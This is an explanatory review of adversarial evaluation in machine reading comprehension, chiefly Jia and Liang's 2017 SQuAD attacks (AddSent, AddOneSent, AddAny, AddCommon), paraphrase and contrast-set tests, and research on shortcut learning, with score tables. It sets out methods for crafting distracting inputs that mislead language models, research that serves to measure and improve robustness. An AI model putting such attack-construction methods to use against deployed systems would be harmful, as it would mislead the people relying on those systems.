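An added sentence tests for overstability because the distractor is close to a sentence that would answer the question, and the model fails to distinguish the two. This failure leads the model to change its answer, even though the altered passage is close to the original and the correct answer stays the same.

Rewording a question tests for oversensitivity, because a model that understands both versions should give the same answer to each. A small edit that changes the correct answer tests for overstability, because the model should now answer differently. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. In a made-up example, the passage is "Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and to Boston in 1881" and the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" One adversary replaces "move" with "relocate"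 in the question. Another adds "Tadakatsu moved to Dallas in 1880" to the end of the passage. A third changes the year in the question to 1881, which makes Boston the correct answer. The table shows how three crude programs, all of which answer the original question correctly, would do on these altered versions.

| Rule the program follows | Reworded question | Added sentence | Changed year |
|---|---|---|---|
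| Return the first city in the passage | right | right | wrong |
| Return the city mentioned with the question's year (the last one, if there are several) | right | wrong | right |
| Do the same, but only in sentences that contain the question's name and verb | wrong | right | right |

The program that returns the first city doesn't use the question, so rewording the question can't change its answer. It also ignores the distractor, but only because the distractor comes last. The program that matches the year is overstable in a different way, because it doesn't check who moved. Requiring the name and the verb to match fixes this but makes the program oversensitive, because it can no longer find an answer when the question contains a synonym.

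Each program has an adversarial accuracy of 100% against two of the adversaries and 0% against the third. "Robust" therefore has to be qualified, as robust to rewording, to added sentences or to a changed year. Even "overstable" covers more than one fault, because the first two programs each pass the test that the other fails.

### Rewording the question

Jia and Liang regard paraphrasing as the direct counterpart of adding invisible noise to an image. They didn't use it because programs in 2017 couldn't paraphrase reliably enough, and "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used paraphrasing in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (2018). They looked for rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a model's prediction, and turned them into simple replacement rules that apply to many examples. A rule might replace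 "What is" with "What's" wherever it occurs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested models for three tasks, including reading comprehension. The rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts had found, so the models of the time were oversensitive as well as overstable. Retraining models on data altered by the rules greatly reduced these mistakes and left accuracy unchanged.

Language models have since made paraphrasing easy, and the harder task now is checking the paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each question in six multiple-choice tests, including RACE, a reading test made from school English exams. They gave the original and reworded questions to 34 models. On average, a model's answer changed between versions for 15% to 30% of questions,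 and most models scored lower on the rewordings than on the originals.

Lunardi and colleagues had not yet had people check whether the rewordings kept the questions' meaning, so it is unclear how much of the variation in the models' answers is oversensitivity. Their evidence that the meaning was kept is indirect. Answers became more varied with each added rewording, regardless of the order, and average accuracy was the same on the first rewording as on the fifth. But the same pattern would appear if every rewording had the same small chance of distorting the question. The results show that wording affected the models' answers, but not how often a change in meaning justified a different answer.

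Faghih and colleagues were more careful about this, although their questions were about facts and mathematics and came without a passage. A language model wrote the rewordings, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the question's meaning. People then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions, with 92% to 98% agreement. Across 13 models, the newest from 2025, average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points. Yet for some models, the verdict on the original question differed from the majority verdict over all its versions in up to 23% of cases. Bad rewordings probably explain little of this, because a single bad one can't normally change the majority verdict.

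Average accuracy hides the changes in a model's answers because they go in both directions. If rewording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average stays the same. For a quite oversensitive model, the gap between standard and adversarial accuracy could therefore be almost zero if the adversary picks one rewording at random, but it would be large if the adversary keeps the rewording that lowers accuracy most.

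### Edits that change the answer

Another way to test for overstability is to change the example so that the old answer becomes wrong, then check whether the model still gives it. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues did this with questions in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), where "undersensitivity" means much the same fault as overstability. Their adversary searches for a variation of a question that differs in meaning from the original but to which the model gives the same answer with even higher probability. For the Super Bowl passage, such a variation might ask about a different Super Bowl.

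Welbl and colleagues count an alteration as successful only if the model gives its old answer with a higher probability than before, even though that answer no longer fits the question. This is more damaging than if the model had become much less confident, because a user could then set a threshold and ignore doubtful answers.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a more general method. A contrast set is a small group of examples made by editing one test example slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. In a task about the order of events, for instance, they changed "once" to "before" in a sentence saying that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as an astronaut. This one-word edit reverses the order of the two events.

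Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of examples within some distance ε of the original, together with their correct answers. They leave the distance undefined and rely on experts to judge what is similar, which makes the standard imprecise. But they keep the edits small for a reason, so that accidental cues stay in place while the answer changes. In DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic and sorting, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. If an editor changes the dates in the passage but not the order of the sentences, a model that relies on that order will give the wrong answer.

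Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets, because adversarial examples change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. They also advise experts not to consult a model while editing, so that the contrast set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. The two methods are less different under Jia and Liang's definition, in which an adversary returns an answer a′ that may differ from the original answer a, and needn't consult the model. An expert who edits each test example once fits this definition, and the edited example is valid if a′ is its correct answer.

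A model can get one version of a question right by accident, so scores on contrast sets need careful interpretation. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) used the example of which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932). Changing "earlier" to "later" reverses the answer, so a model that always picks the second film named gets the original right and the altered version wrong. Over many such pairs it would score 50%, which might look like partial understanding. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore count a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly, which would give this model a score of 0%. Gardner and colleagues apply the same rule to whole contrast sets and call the result consistency.

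Ray Choudhury and colleagues also wrote 100 alterations that each add a sentence to the passage to change the correct answer, while leaving the old answer in the text. These look much like Jia and Liang's alterations, but the model should use the new information instead of ignoring it. A model that had learned to disregard added sentences would pass Jia and Liang's test and fail this one.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Writing roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. The team doubted that a program could write them, because changing an example so that its answer changes mostly requires a model that can already perform the task. Language models have weakened this objection. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025)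 used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 altered examples for a task about whether one statement follows from another, and people reviewed a random 10% of them. That is enough to detect widespread errors, but the other 90% may contain individual mistakes, which would matter most when testing strong models.

### Why a sentence, and why at the end

In 2017, adding a sentence to the passage made validity much easier to check than paraphrasing did. After a paraphrase, someone has to compare the whole altered text with the original to see whether it still supports the answer. An added sentence leaves the evidence for the correct answer in place, word for word, so someone only has to check whether the new sentence contradicts it. A crowdworker can do this in a few seconds. Jia and Liang also thought that models relied on words shared between question and passage, and adding a sentence with many of the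 question's words but a different meaning tests this directly.

They describe the decision to put the sentence at the end of the passage as somewhat arbitrary. They could also have put it at the beginning, but readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to introduce its topic. Putting it in the middle was riskier because it could change what later words refer to. For example, the Super Bowl passage begins with a sentence about Peyton Manning and continues, "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". If the sentence about Jeff Dean came between them, "he" would seem to mean Dean, and the passage would make a false claim about the record.

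## The 2017 experiments: four adversaries against sixteen models

Jia and Liang built four adversaries that each add text to the end of the passage. AddSent and AddOneSent add a grammatical sentence, while AddAny and AddCommon add ten words that don't have to make sense.

### How AddSent builds a sentence

AddSent, the main adversary, turns the question into a statement that looks like an answer but is about something else. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

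A program first alters the question's words. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". The question is now "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original example.

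The program then chooses a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and abbreviations, and picked one fake answer for each by hand, such as "Jeff Dean" for people. The software that assigns the types classified the correct answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, so the program used the fake answer for that type, "Central Park".

About 50 hand-written rules turn altered questions and fake answers into statements. One rule applies to questions made up of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It drops the question word and puts the fake answer after the noun phrase, as in "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

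That sentence is odd but grammatical. The rules can also produce broken English. For example, they turned "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" into "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." So five crowdworkers independently edit each sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. In a talk about the work, Jia and Liang showed edited versions for the Tesla question, including "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago".

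Finally, AddSent runs the model on each approved version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This step requires only the model's answers, at most five per question. If the workers approved no version, AddSent returns the original example.

This search is narrow because the versions for one question are all edits of the same sentence and differ mainly in phrasing. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia noted that the work lacked a way to generate many different distracting sentences automatically.

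The released data indicates how many versions the workers approved. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 items for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, which uses one version per question. Jia and Liang ran the adversaries on 1,000 questions, and both files seem to include the 1,000 unaltered originals. If so, workers approved at least one sentence for 787 questions, with an average of about 3.3 each, and the adversary could only return the original for the other 213.

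### Why the sentences might distract a model

One question in the talk asks after what year the number of new Huguenot colonists declined. According to the passage, quite a few Huguenot settlers arrived in the Cape as late as 1700, and "thereafter, the numbers declined", so the correct answer is 1700. AddSent added the sentence "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675", and the BiDAF ensemble changed its answer to 1675.

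The added sentence contains a year and seven of the question's ten words, far more of those words than the part of the passage with the real evidence. A model that picks a year surrounded by the question's words would answer 1675, whereas a reader would notice that the sentence is about Acadians.

The Super Bowl example is more surprising. The ensemble changes its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean when the passage includes an added sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. But the question contains "Super", "XXXIII" and "38", which all appear close to Elway's name and not in the added sentence, so counting exact matches near each name should favour Elway.

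The ensemble may still have chosen Jeff Dean for two reasons. First, the word "quarterback" comes directly before his name, while the passage never calls Elway a quarterback. Second, AddSent picks replacement names and numbers whose word vectors are close to those of the originals. A network that starts from similar vectors gets similar input for 37 and 38, so a near match may count almost as much as an exact one.

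### AddOneSent

AddOneSent adds one approved sentence, picked at random. It relies only on Jia and Liang's expectation that models are overstable, and uses neither the model nor any training data.

AddSent draws on the same pool of sentences as AddOneSent but uses the one that gives the model its lowest score. The difference between a model's scores under the two therefore shows how much of its drop under AddSent comes from this selection.

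### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny searches for a sequence of ten words, grammatical or not, that makes the model fail. It starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. It then goes through the ten positions in random order, trying 20 more random common words and every word of the question at each one, and keeps the word that lowers the model's score the most.

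To measure the damage, AddAny uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. It looks for the word that minimises the expected F1,

$$\sum_{y} P(y)\, F_1(y, a)$$

where y runs over the possible answers, P(y) is the model's probability for y when the added words are in the passage, and a is the correct answer. The sum is the average F1 the model would get if it drew its answer at random according to these probabilities.

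The search uses the model's probabilities because changing a single word rarely changes the top answer. Suppose a change lowers the probability of "Prague" from 0.9 to 0.7 and moves the rest to answers that share no words with it. The model still answers "Prague", so its actual score stays at 1. But the expected F1 drops from 0.9 to 0.7, so the search favors the new word. Several such changes together can produce a wrong answer.

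The search stops as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If it hasn't succeeded after three passes through the ten positions, it adds four more random strings and searches from all of them in parallel for up to three more passes. For a ten-word question, one pass over one string tries about 300 variants, so a full search takes roughly 5,000 queries, compared with at most five for AddSent.

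In the talk, Jia and Liang showed a search against the BiDAF ensemble for the question about which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The search began with "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". Early on, "city" replaced "theory" and "what" replaced "applied". The final string was "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move", and the ensemble answered "medical" instead of "Prague".

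The final string is full of words from the question, which are an obvious way to attract a model's attention. AddCommon tests whether a search can succeed without relying on them. It works like AddAny but tries only common words, so it can include a question word only if that word is common. For the Tesla question, it produced "finally back would move york hotel through then immediately later", and the ensemble answered "york hotel".

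The added words sometimes make a model choose a wrong answer from the original passage. One question asks which act sets the terms for judging the sanity of people who want to sit in the Scottish Parliament. The correct answer is the Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003. After AddCommon added ten unrelated words, beginning with "english our programs industry", the ensemble switched to the British Nationality Act 1981, which the passage mentions in connection with other qualifications for members.

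### The test

Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set instead of the whole set because AddAny and AddCommon can require thousands of queries per question. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an average score is at most 1.6 points. That is precise enough to measure a drop of 30 or 40 points but not to rank models that are one or two points apart.

Jia and Liang designed the adversaries using four models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. Once the method was finished, they tested it on twelve other published models to check that it didn't depend on peculiarities of the first four. The twelve included the logistic regression that Rajpurkar and colleagues released with SQuAD. Jia and Liang ran AddAny and AddCommon only on the first four models because these two adversaries need answer probabilities, which weren't available for some of the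 others.

### The scores

The table gives F1 scores. The AddOneSent averages are calculated from the individual models' scores.

| Reader | Unaltered | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 38.9 | 7.6 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
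| Average of these four | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 6.7 |
| Average of all sixteen | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | – | – |
| Human readers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | – | – |

Under AddSent, the average F1 score of the sixteen models fell 39 points, from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a single random sentence accounts for about 29 of those points, and choosing the version that hurts each model most accounts for the other ten. Most of the drop therefore doesn't depend on tailoring the sentence to the model.

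The average score understates the effect of adding a sentence because it includes the questions that AddSent did not change. If there were 213 of these and they were about as hard as the rest, the models scored about 75 on them and about 26 on the 787 questions with an added sentence.

The twelve models that Jia and Liang had held back fell from about 75 to 38, a drop of 37 points, compared with 44 for the development models. The adversaries may have been slightly better suited to the development models, BiDAF and Match-LSTM, or those two may have been easier to distract. Either way, the effect was not limited to those two designs.

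Every model lost at least 27 points under AddSent. The Mnemonic Reader did best, with 46.6 as a single network and 46.2 as an ensemble. Jia and Liang suggest, though they didn't test it, that this is because the model has a layer that compares distant parts of the passage. Such a layer might help it gather all the evidence for the correct answer and so give that answer a higher probability than the fake one.

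Standard accuracy poorly predicted how the better models would rank under AddSent. A ReasoNet ensemble had the highest standard score, 81.1, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader had 69.3. Under AddSent they scored 39.4 and 37.8, so the ensemble's lead shrank from almost 12 points to less than two.

The logistic regression, which uses hand-designed features instead of a neural network, fell from 50.4 to 23.2. It lost 54% of its score, much like the average model, which lost 52%, so the weakness isn't specific to neural networks. All the models learned from SQuAD and had to choose a span from the passage even if none was convincing.

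Jia and Liang tested five designs, each as a single network and as an ensemble. Using an ensemble raised standard accuracy by 3 points on average but accuracy under AddSent by only about half a point. An ensemble corrects mistakes that only a few of its copies make. It doesn't help when all the copies take their answer from the distractor, which probably happened under AddSent. Against AddCommon, the BiDAF and Match-LSTM ensembles scored 11 or 12 points higher than the single networks, perhaps because different meaningless words mislead each copy.

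AddAny reduced the four models' average score to 6.7, partly because it can try thousands of strings on each question. It also doesn't need crowdworkers to approve a sentence, so it can lower scores further by altering all 1,000 examples.

AddCommon's average of 46.1 is close to AddOneSent's 43.4, but the two methods work very differently. AddCommon uses long searches against each model to make up for words that have little to do with the question. AddOneSent does no searching and relies on one sentence that resembles the question. Resemblance to the question therefore seems to substitute for a great deal of searching.

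### Human readers and the worst of five

To check whether the altered passages also misled people, Jia and Liang showed each one to three crowdworkers, who copied their answers from the passage. They scored the majority answer, or one picked at random if all three differed. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. Jia and Liang couldn't run AddAny on people because it needs too many queries.

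The drop of 13.1 points under AddSent suggests at first that the sentences confuse people quite badly, but much of it probably comes from taking the worst result over up to five versions. Suppose each group of three workers answers correctly 92.6% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the other groups. If five groups read the same unaltered passage, the chance that all five answer correctly is

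$$0.926^5 \approx 0.68$$

People would then score only 68% without any distraction at all.

The real score was higher than 68 because most questions had fewer than five versions, and some had none. With 3.3 versions for 787 questions and only the original for the other 213, the same calculation gives about 81%, close to the 79.5 that Jia and Liang measured. But mistakes aren't fully independent, because people tend to miss the same hard questions. Ordinary lapses therefore probably lowered the score less than this calculation implies, and the added sentences must have misled some readers.

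The models of 2017 don't make careless mistakes of this kind, because they always return the answer with the highest probability. A model that reads the same passage five times gives the same answer each time. As Jia and Liang explained in the talk, a crowd's answers are more like random draws, and picking the worst case magnifies the randomness. Picking the worst case can also lower a model's score, but only if the model's answer depends on how the added sentence is phrased.

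AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison between people and models because each gets one attempt at one altered passage. Its added sentences lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen models' scores by almost 29 points on average.

### What the failures look like

Jia and Liang next examined the errors of the four development models under AddSent. They counted an example as a failure if the model answered the original exactly right but the altered version wrong. In 96.6% of failures, the model chose text from the added sentence. People did so in only 27.3% of their failures, by the same definition.

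The two figures suggest that humans and models erred for different reasons. Most human errors had no visible connection to the added sentence, as one would expect of ordinary lapses. Nearly all the models' errors were visibly connected to it, which fits the idea, but doesn't prove, that the models chose answers of the right type near the question's words.

The wrong answers were mostly about as long as correct ones. BiDAF sometimes marked a very long span because it chooses the first and last words of an answer separately, so it can start an answer in the original passage and end it in the added sentence. The answer was longer than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set, in 5.0% of the single network's failures and 1.6% of the ensemble's. Match-LSTM has a built-in rule against very long answers.

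Jia and Liang manually checked 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble. Besides the one incompatible sentence, they found seven minor grammatical errors, none of which made a sentence hard to understand.

In 75 of the 100 failures, the added sentence used a different name from the one in the question. In 33 it used an antonym of one of the question's words, and in 17 a different number or date. Some sentences had more than one of these changes. A reader who confuses two people, or takes "foreign" for "domestic", hasn't followed what the sentence is about.

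In seven cases the crowdworkers had made other changes while editing, and some of the resulting sentences were hardly plausible as answers. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", which gives no method. The ensemble answered "corruption", which isn't the right type of answer. The added sentence therefore didn't always need a convincing fake answer to mislead the model.

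### Which questions and sentences matter

The BiDAF ensemble did better under AddSent when the question shared an exact sequence of words with the original passage. Of its successes (examples it still answered correctly), 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the passage, compared with 21.0% of its failures. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high for questions with such a sequence.

A plausible explanation is that the shared sequence makes the real evidence match the question closely. AddSent usually changes some of the words in such a sequence, so the distractor matches less well. If so, the ensemble succeeded on these questions because the wording happened to favour the right sentence, and the successes aren't good evidence of careful reading.

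The ensemble also failed less often on short questions. Those of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute this to how many words the question shares with the added sentence. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the overlap when the question is short but leaves many shared words when it is long.

The examples that AddSent returned unaltered may affect both comparisons. A model that answered the original correctly will also answer an identical copy correctly, so these would count as successes. If 213 questions were unaltered, as estimated, they could make up about half of the ensemble's successes. If short questions were left unaltered more often, because the program had nothing to change or the workers had nothing they could approve, the comparison would exaggerate how well the ensemble resists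 distractors on short questions.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients to analyse a newer network with a standard score of 84.6 F1. The method estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the model's probability for its answer. It starts from an empty question, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up each word's influence along the way.

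The researchers took 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a question the network had originally answered correctly and an AddSent sentence. Adding the sentence made the network answer incorrectly in 508 cases. When the sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had contributed strongly to the original answer, the attack failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% in the other cases.

The network therefore used some of the question's content, and a distractor without the words it relied on was less likely to succeed. But the network also ignored words that matter. In a question about whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, "Super" had little effect on the network's answer, and a sentence about a different event, Champ Bowl XXV, changed that answer.

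Mudrakarta and colleagues used this to repair sentences that had failed to fool the network. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the sentence "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" failed, but it worked when they changed "Bracco" to "Melfi". The new sentence is still compatible with the right answer, because a mayor isn't a count. In some other examples they also moved the sentence to the beginning of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only reason those attacks succeeded.

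AddSent replaces words without checking which ones the model uses, so it often weakens its own distractors. An adversary that kept those words could probably lower scores further. Its distractors would also need stricter validity checks, since a sentence that keeps more of the question's words is more likely to answer the question by accident.

### Transfer between models

Jia and Liang also tested each of the four development models on the examples that AddSent and AddAny had chosen for the other three. If models fail for shared reasons, an example chosen to fool one should often fool another.

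With AddSent, the four models averaged 31.3 on sentences chosen to mislead them and about 36 on sentences chosen to mislead another model. The latter average is well below the 43.4 they averaged under AddOneSent, so a wording that especially lowers one model's score tends to lower the others' too. The models seem to be vulnerable to some of the same phrasings, as well as to sentences that resemble the question in general.

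With AddAny, models averaged 6.7 on strings built for them and about 51 on strings built for another model. The second figure is still about 25 points below standard accuracy, so the strings aren't completely specific to one model. But most of AddAny's advantage over AddSent comes from fitting the string to the model it searches against.

Strings usually transferred a little better between the single and ensemble versions of the same design than between different designs. The clearest case was BiDAF under AddAny, where strings built against the ensemble reduced the single network to 25.0, while strings built against the single network reduced the ensemble only to 46.4. A string that works against an ensemble has to work on several trained copies, which probably makes it more likely to work on another. The asymmetry was weaker for Match-LSTM, where the single network scored 44.9 on the ensemble's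 strings and the ensemble scored 54.1 on the single network's.

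## From the gap to shortcuts, and from shortcuts to understanding

Jia and Liang took the gap between standard and adversarial accuracy as evidence that the models of 2017 relied on superficial cues and didn't really understand what they read. One can set out the reasoning as six statements:

1. Standard accuracy rewards any cue that picks out the right answer on most test examples.
2. A valid, close alteration can disable such a cue and leave a competent reader unaffected.
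3. When an adversary makes such alterations, the model's score falls and the human score hardly does.
4. So the model relied on the cue.
5. Relying on the cue is incompatible with understanding the passage.
6. So the standard score overstates understanding.

The 2017 experiments support statements 2 and 3 well, since adding one random sentence lowered the sixteen models' scores by almost 29 points on average and human readers' scores by only 3.4. The rest of the argument needs other evidence.

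### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models each score 80% on a test of 100 questions. The first, a matcher, returns the phrase of the right type that has the most words from the question around it, and this happens to be the correct answer 80 times. The second, a reader, works out what every passage means but has a one-in-five chance of a random error on each question.

Standard accuracy can't separate the two, because it only counts right answers. A larger test would just measure the same 80% more precisely for both.

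Now suppose an adversary adds one distractor sentence to each passage. In 60 of the 80 passages where the matcher was right, the distractor contains more of the question's words than the real evidence does, so the matcher falls to 20%. The reader notices that the new sentence is about something else and stays at about 80%. The gap is 60 points for the matcher and roughly zero for the reader.

This works only because each passage gets a single distractor. If each passage were scored on the worst of five distractors, the reader's mistakes would add up, as people's did under AddSent, and its score would drop to 33%. That gap would look like evidence of a shortcut. The matcher would stay near 20% if the five distractors shared most of their words.

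### Evidence that shortcuts work

If standard accuracy rewards shortcuts, a model should be able to score well without doing the reading the test was meant to require. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) checked this on five datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They scrambled either the questions or the passages, so that only the other carried any information, and trained models on the result.

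Withholding a usable question or passage made surprisingly little difference on some datasets. On bAbI, a set of 20 simple tasks that a program generates from templates, models without a usable question scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a model without a usable passage scored 91%, compared with 93% for the model given both. In another dataset, the task is to fill in the missing word in a sentence from a children's book. When the missing word was a verb, a model did slightly better without the preceding story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%).

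SQuAD did much better. A network that normally scored 79.1 F1 got only 14.8 without the right question and 4.0 without the right passage, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed. But these results don't rule out shortcuts in SQuAD. A model that looks for a date near the question's words needs both the question and the passage, so scrambling either one makes that shortcut fail too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows the same problem in synthetic and real datasets, where a model that sees half the input fails even though the full input contains a trivial pattern.

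Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, used a less drastic method. They fine-tuned BERT-large on ten datasets and then altered the test texts in twelve ways, each of which removed something that a particular reading skill would need. The table shows some of the results for SQuAD.

| Text given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
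| Original | 91.5 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 90.3 |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 80.7 |
| Only the passage text that shares most words with the question | 68.5 |
| Words shuffled within each passage sentence | 62.1 |
| Every word replaced by a code for its part of speech and identity | 61.2 |
| All words of the passage shuffled together | 35.9 |
| Question reduced to its question word, such as "who" | 15.2 |

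The score of 61.2 is probably the most striking. For this test, the researchers trained the model on coded text too. Each word has the same code throughout a passage and its question, so the model can detect which words recur but has no information about what they mean. When asked to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes, the model correctly picked the three codes that stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous".

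Word order also matters less than one would expect. The model scored 62.1 on shuffled sentences after training on normal ones, but 82.4 after training on shuffled sentences as well. Proper word order within sentences therefore adds only about nine points to its score.

These results show what the questions require, not how a model answers them when the text is intact. Sugawara and colleagues also checked by hand 20 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly. They judged that a person could answer 14 of the 20 from shuffled sentences and 14 of the 20 from coded text. A person or model that can understand shuffled sentences may still read ordinary ones properly, but passing a test that doesn't require word order isn't good evidence of the ability to use it.

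The keyword shortcut doesn't work everywhere. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) reports that on 800 questions from RACE, the test made from school English exams, a rule that picked the option whose words best matched the passage in meaning scored 27.3%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. RACE has other weaknesses, though. Sugawara and colleagues' model scored 34.9% on it when given only the answer options. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, likewise found that systems beat chance with little or none of the passage, because general knowledge is often enough to answer the questions. Adding sentences full of question words would do little to expose a model that relies on general knowledge, so interpreting a small gap requires considering which shortcuts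 the test allows.

### Why models learn the shortcut first

A model could in principle learn to read properly even when a shortcut would be enough. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why models often don't. They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD examples, a hard one that requires recognising a paraphrase and an easy one that can also be answered with a shortcut.

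In one example, the question asks who held a certain distinction in music. The passage in the hard version names both Beyoncé and someone called Lisa. To choose between them, a model has to recognise that "named the most influential music girl" means much the same as "rated as the most powerful female musician". The easy version leaves out the sentence about Lisa. Beyoncé is then the only person in the passage, so a model can find the answer from the word "who" alone.

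Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF on different mixtures of the two versions and tested it on hard questions. It scored 69 F1 after training on hard questions alone, and 55 when 90% of the training questions were easy. So the network could have learned more about paraphrase than it did when most of its training questions had a shortcut.

The shortcut also takes less training. BERT reached 90 F1 on easy training questions after 250 steps and on hard ones after 350 steps. When the researchers blocked part of its last layer, BERT needed 96 unblocked units to reach 91 F1 on easy questions and 384 to reach it on hard ones. When the training data mixed both kinds of question, scores on the easy ones rose first.

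Lai and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, which at first leads to the shortcut. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it answers most training questions correctly. If 90% of them are easy, the few remaining errors provide little pressure to learn anything harder.

The experiment covers only one skill, and the paraphrases were made by machine-translating text into other languages and back. When the researchers checked 80 questions, 4 had no answer because of bad paraphrases, and 6 of the 36 answerable hard ones didn't require the skill. Still, the comparison is good because the two versions are so similar. It gives a plausible reason to expect models trained on SQuAD to learn shortcuts, since many of its questions allow them.

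### From the gap to the cue

Even so, a shortcut can exist without a particular model using it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that a model trained on half the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. The half-input model has to use whatever cues are in its half, but a model trained on the full input may not use those cues.

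*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested whether models rely on such shortcuts when judging if a statement follows from another, called the context. It took examples that a model could label correctly without the context, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even though the other statement alone strongly suggested the original label. The presence of shortcuts in a test therefore doesn't prove that a particular model relies on them.

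Adversarial accuracy is better evidence because it tests the model in question on whole passages. The errors also point to the cue, since 96.6% of failures under AddSent were answers taken from the added sentence.

The drop in score may instead show only that the models were never trained to reject decoys. SQuAD's training passages are ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, and probably few of them contain a second sentence that nearly answers the question but concerns a different person or year. Every question also has an answer in its passage. A model can therefore do well in training by always choosing the best match. People, by contrast, have had years of practice at telling similar names and events apart.

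This explains why a model would rely on the cue, so it doesn't count against the claim that the model does. But Lai and colleagues' results suggest that BiDAF could have learned to look beyond answer types if more of its training questions had required it. The gap is therefore evidence about a network trained in a particular way, not about what that type of network could learn.

A more sceptical version is that a passage with an odd last sentence is so unlike the training data that the model's response is no evidence of how it handles ordinary text. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* raises a similar objection to testing a trained model by deleting part of its input. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the deleted part, or it may be reacting unpredictably to strange input.

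The models' wrong answers cluster in the added distractor sentence, so it is unlikely that the sentence merely disrupted the models. Disruption would have scattered the errors across the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues also found that attacks failed more often when the added sentence lacked a word that had strongly influenced the original answer. The models apparently processed altered passages the same way they processed normal ones.

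But the 2017 models probably didn't rely on the cue alone. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks the sentence closest to the question and then a name, date or other item of the expected type. Its best version scored 26.7 F1 on SQuAD. On a dataset of questions about what pronouns and other expressions refer to, it scored 21.5, while the weakest network they tested scored 50.9. Even weak networks must therefore use a better strategy than the program's, or several strategies at once. The 2017 models relied on the cue only in the sense that it often outweighed everything else.

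### A three-part criterion

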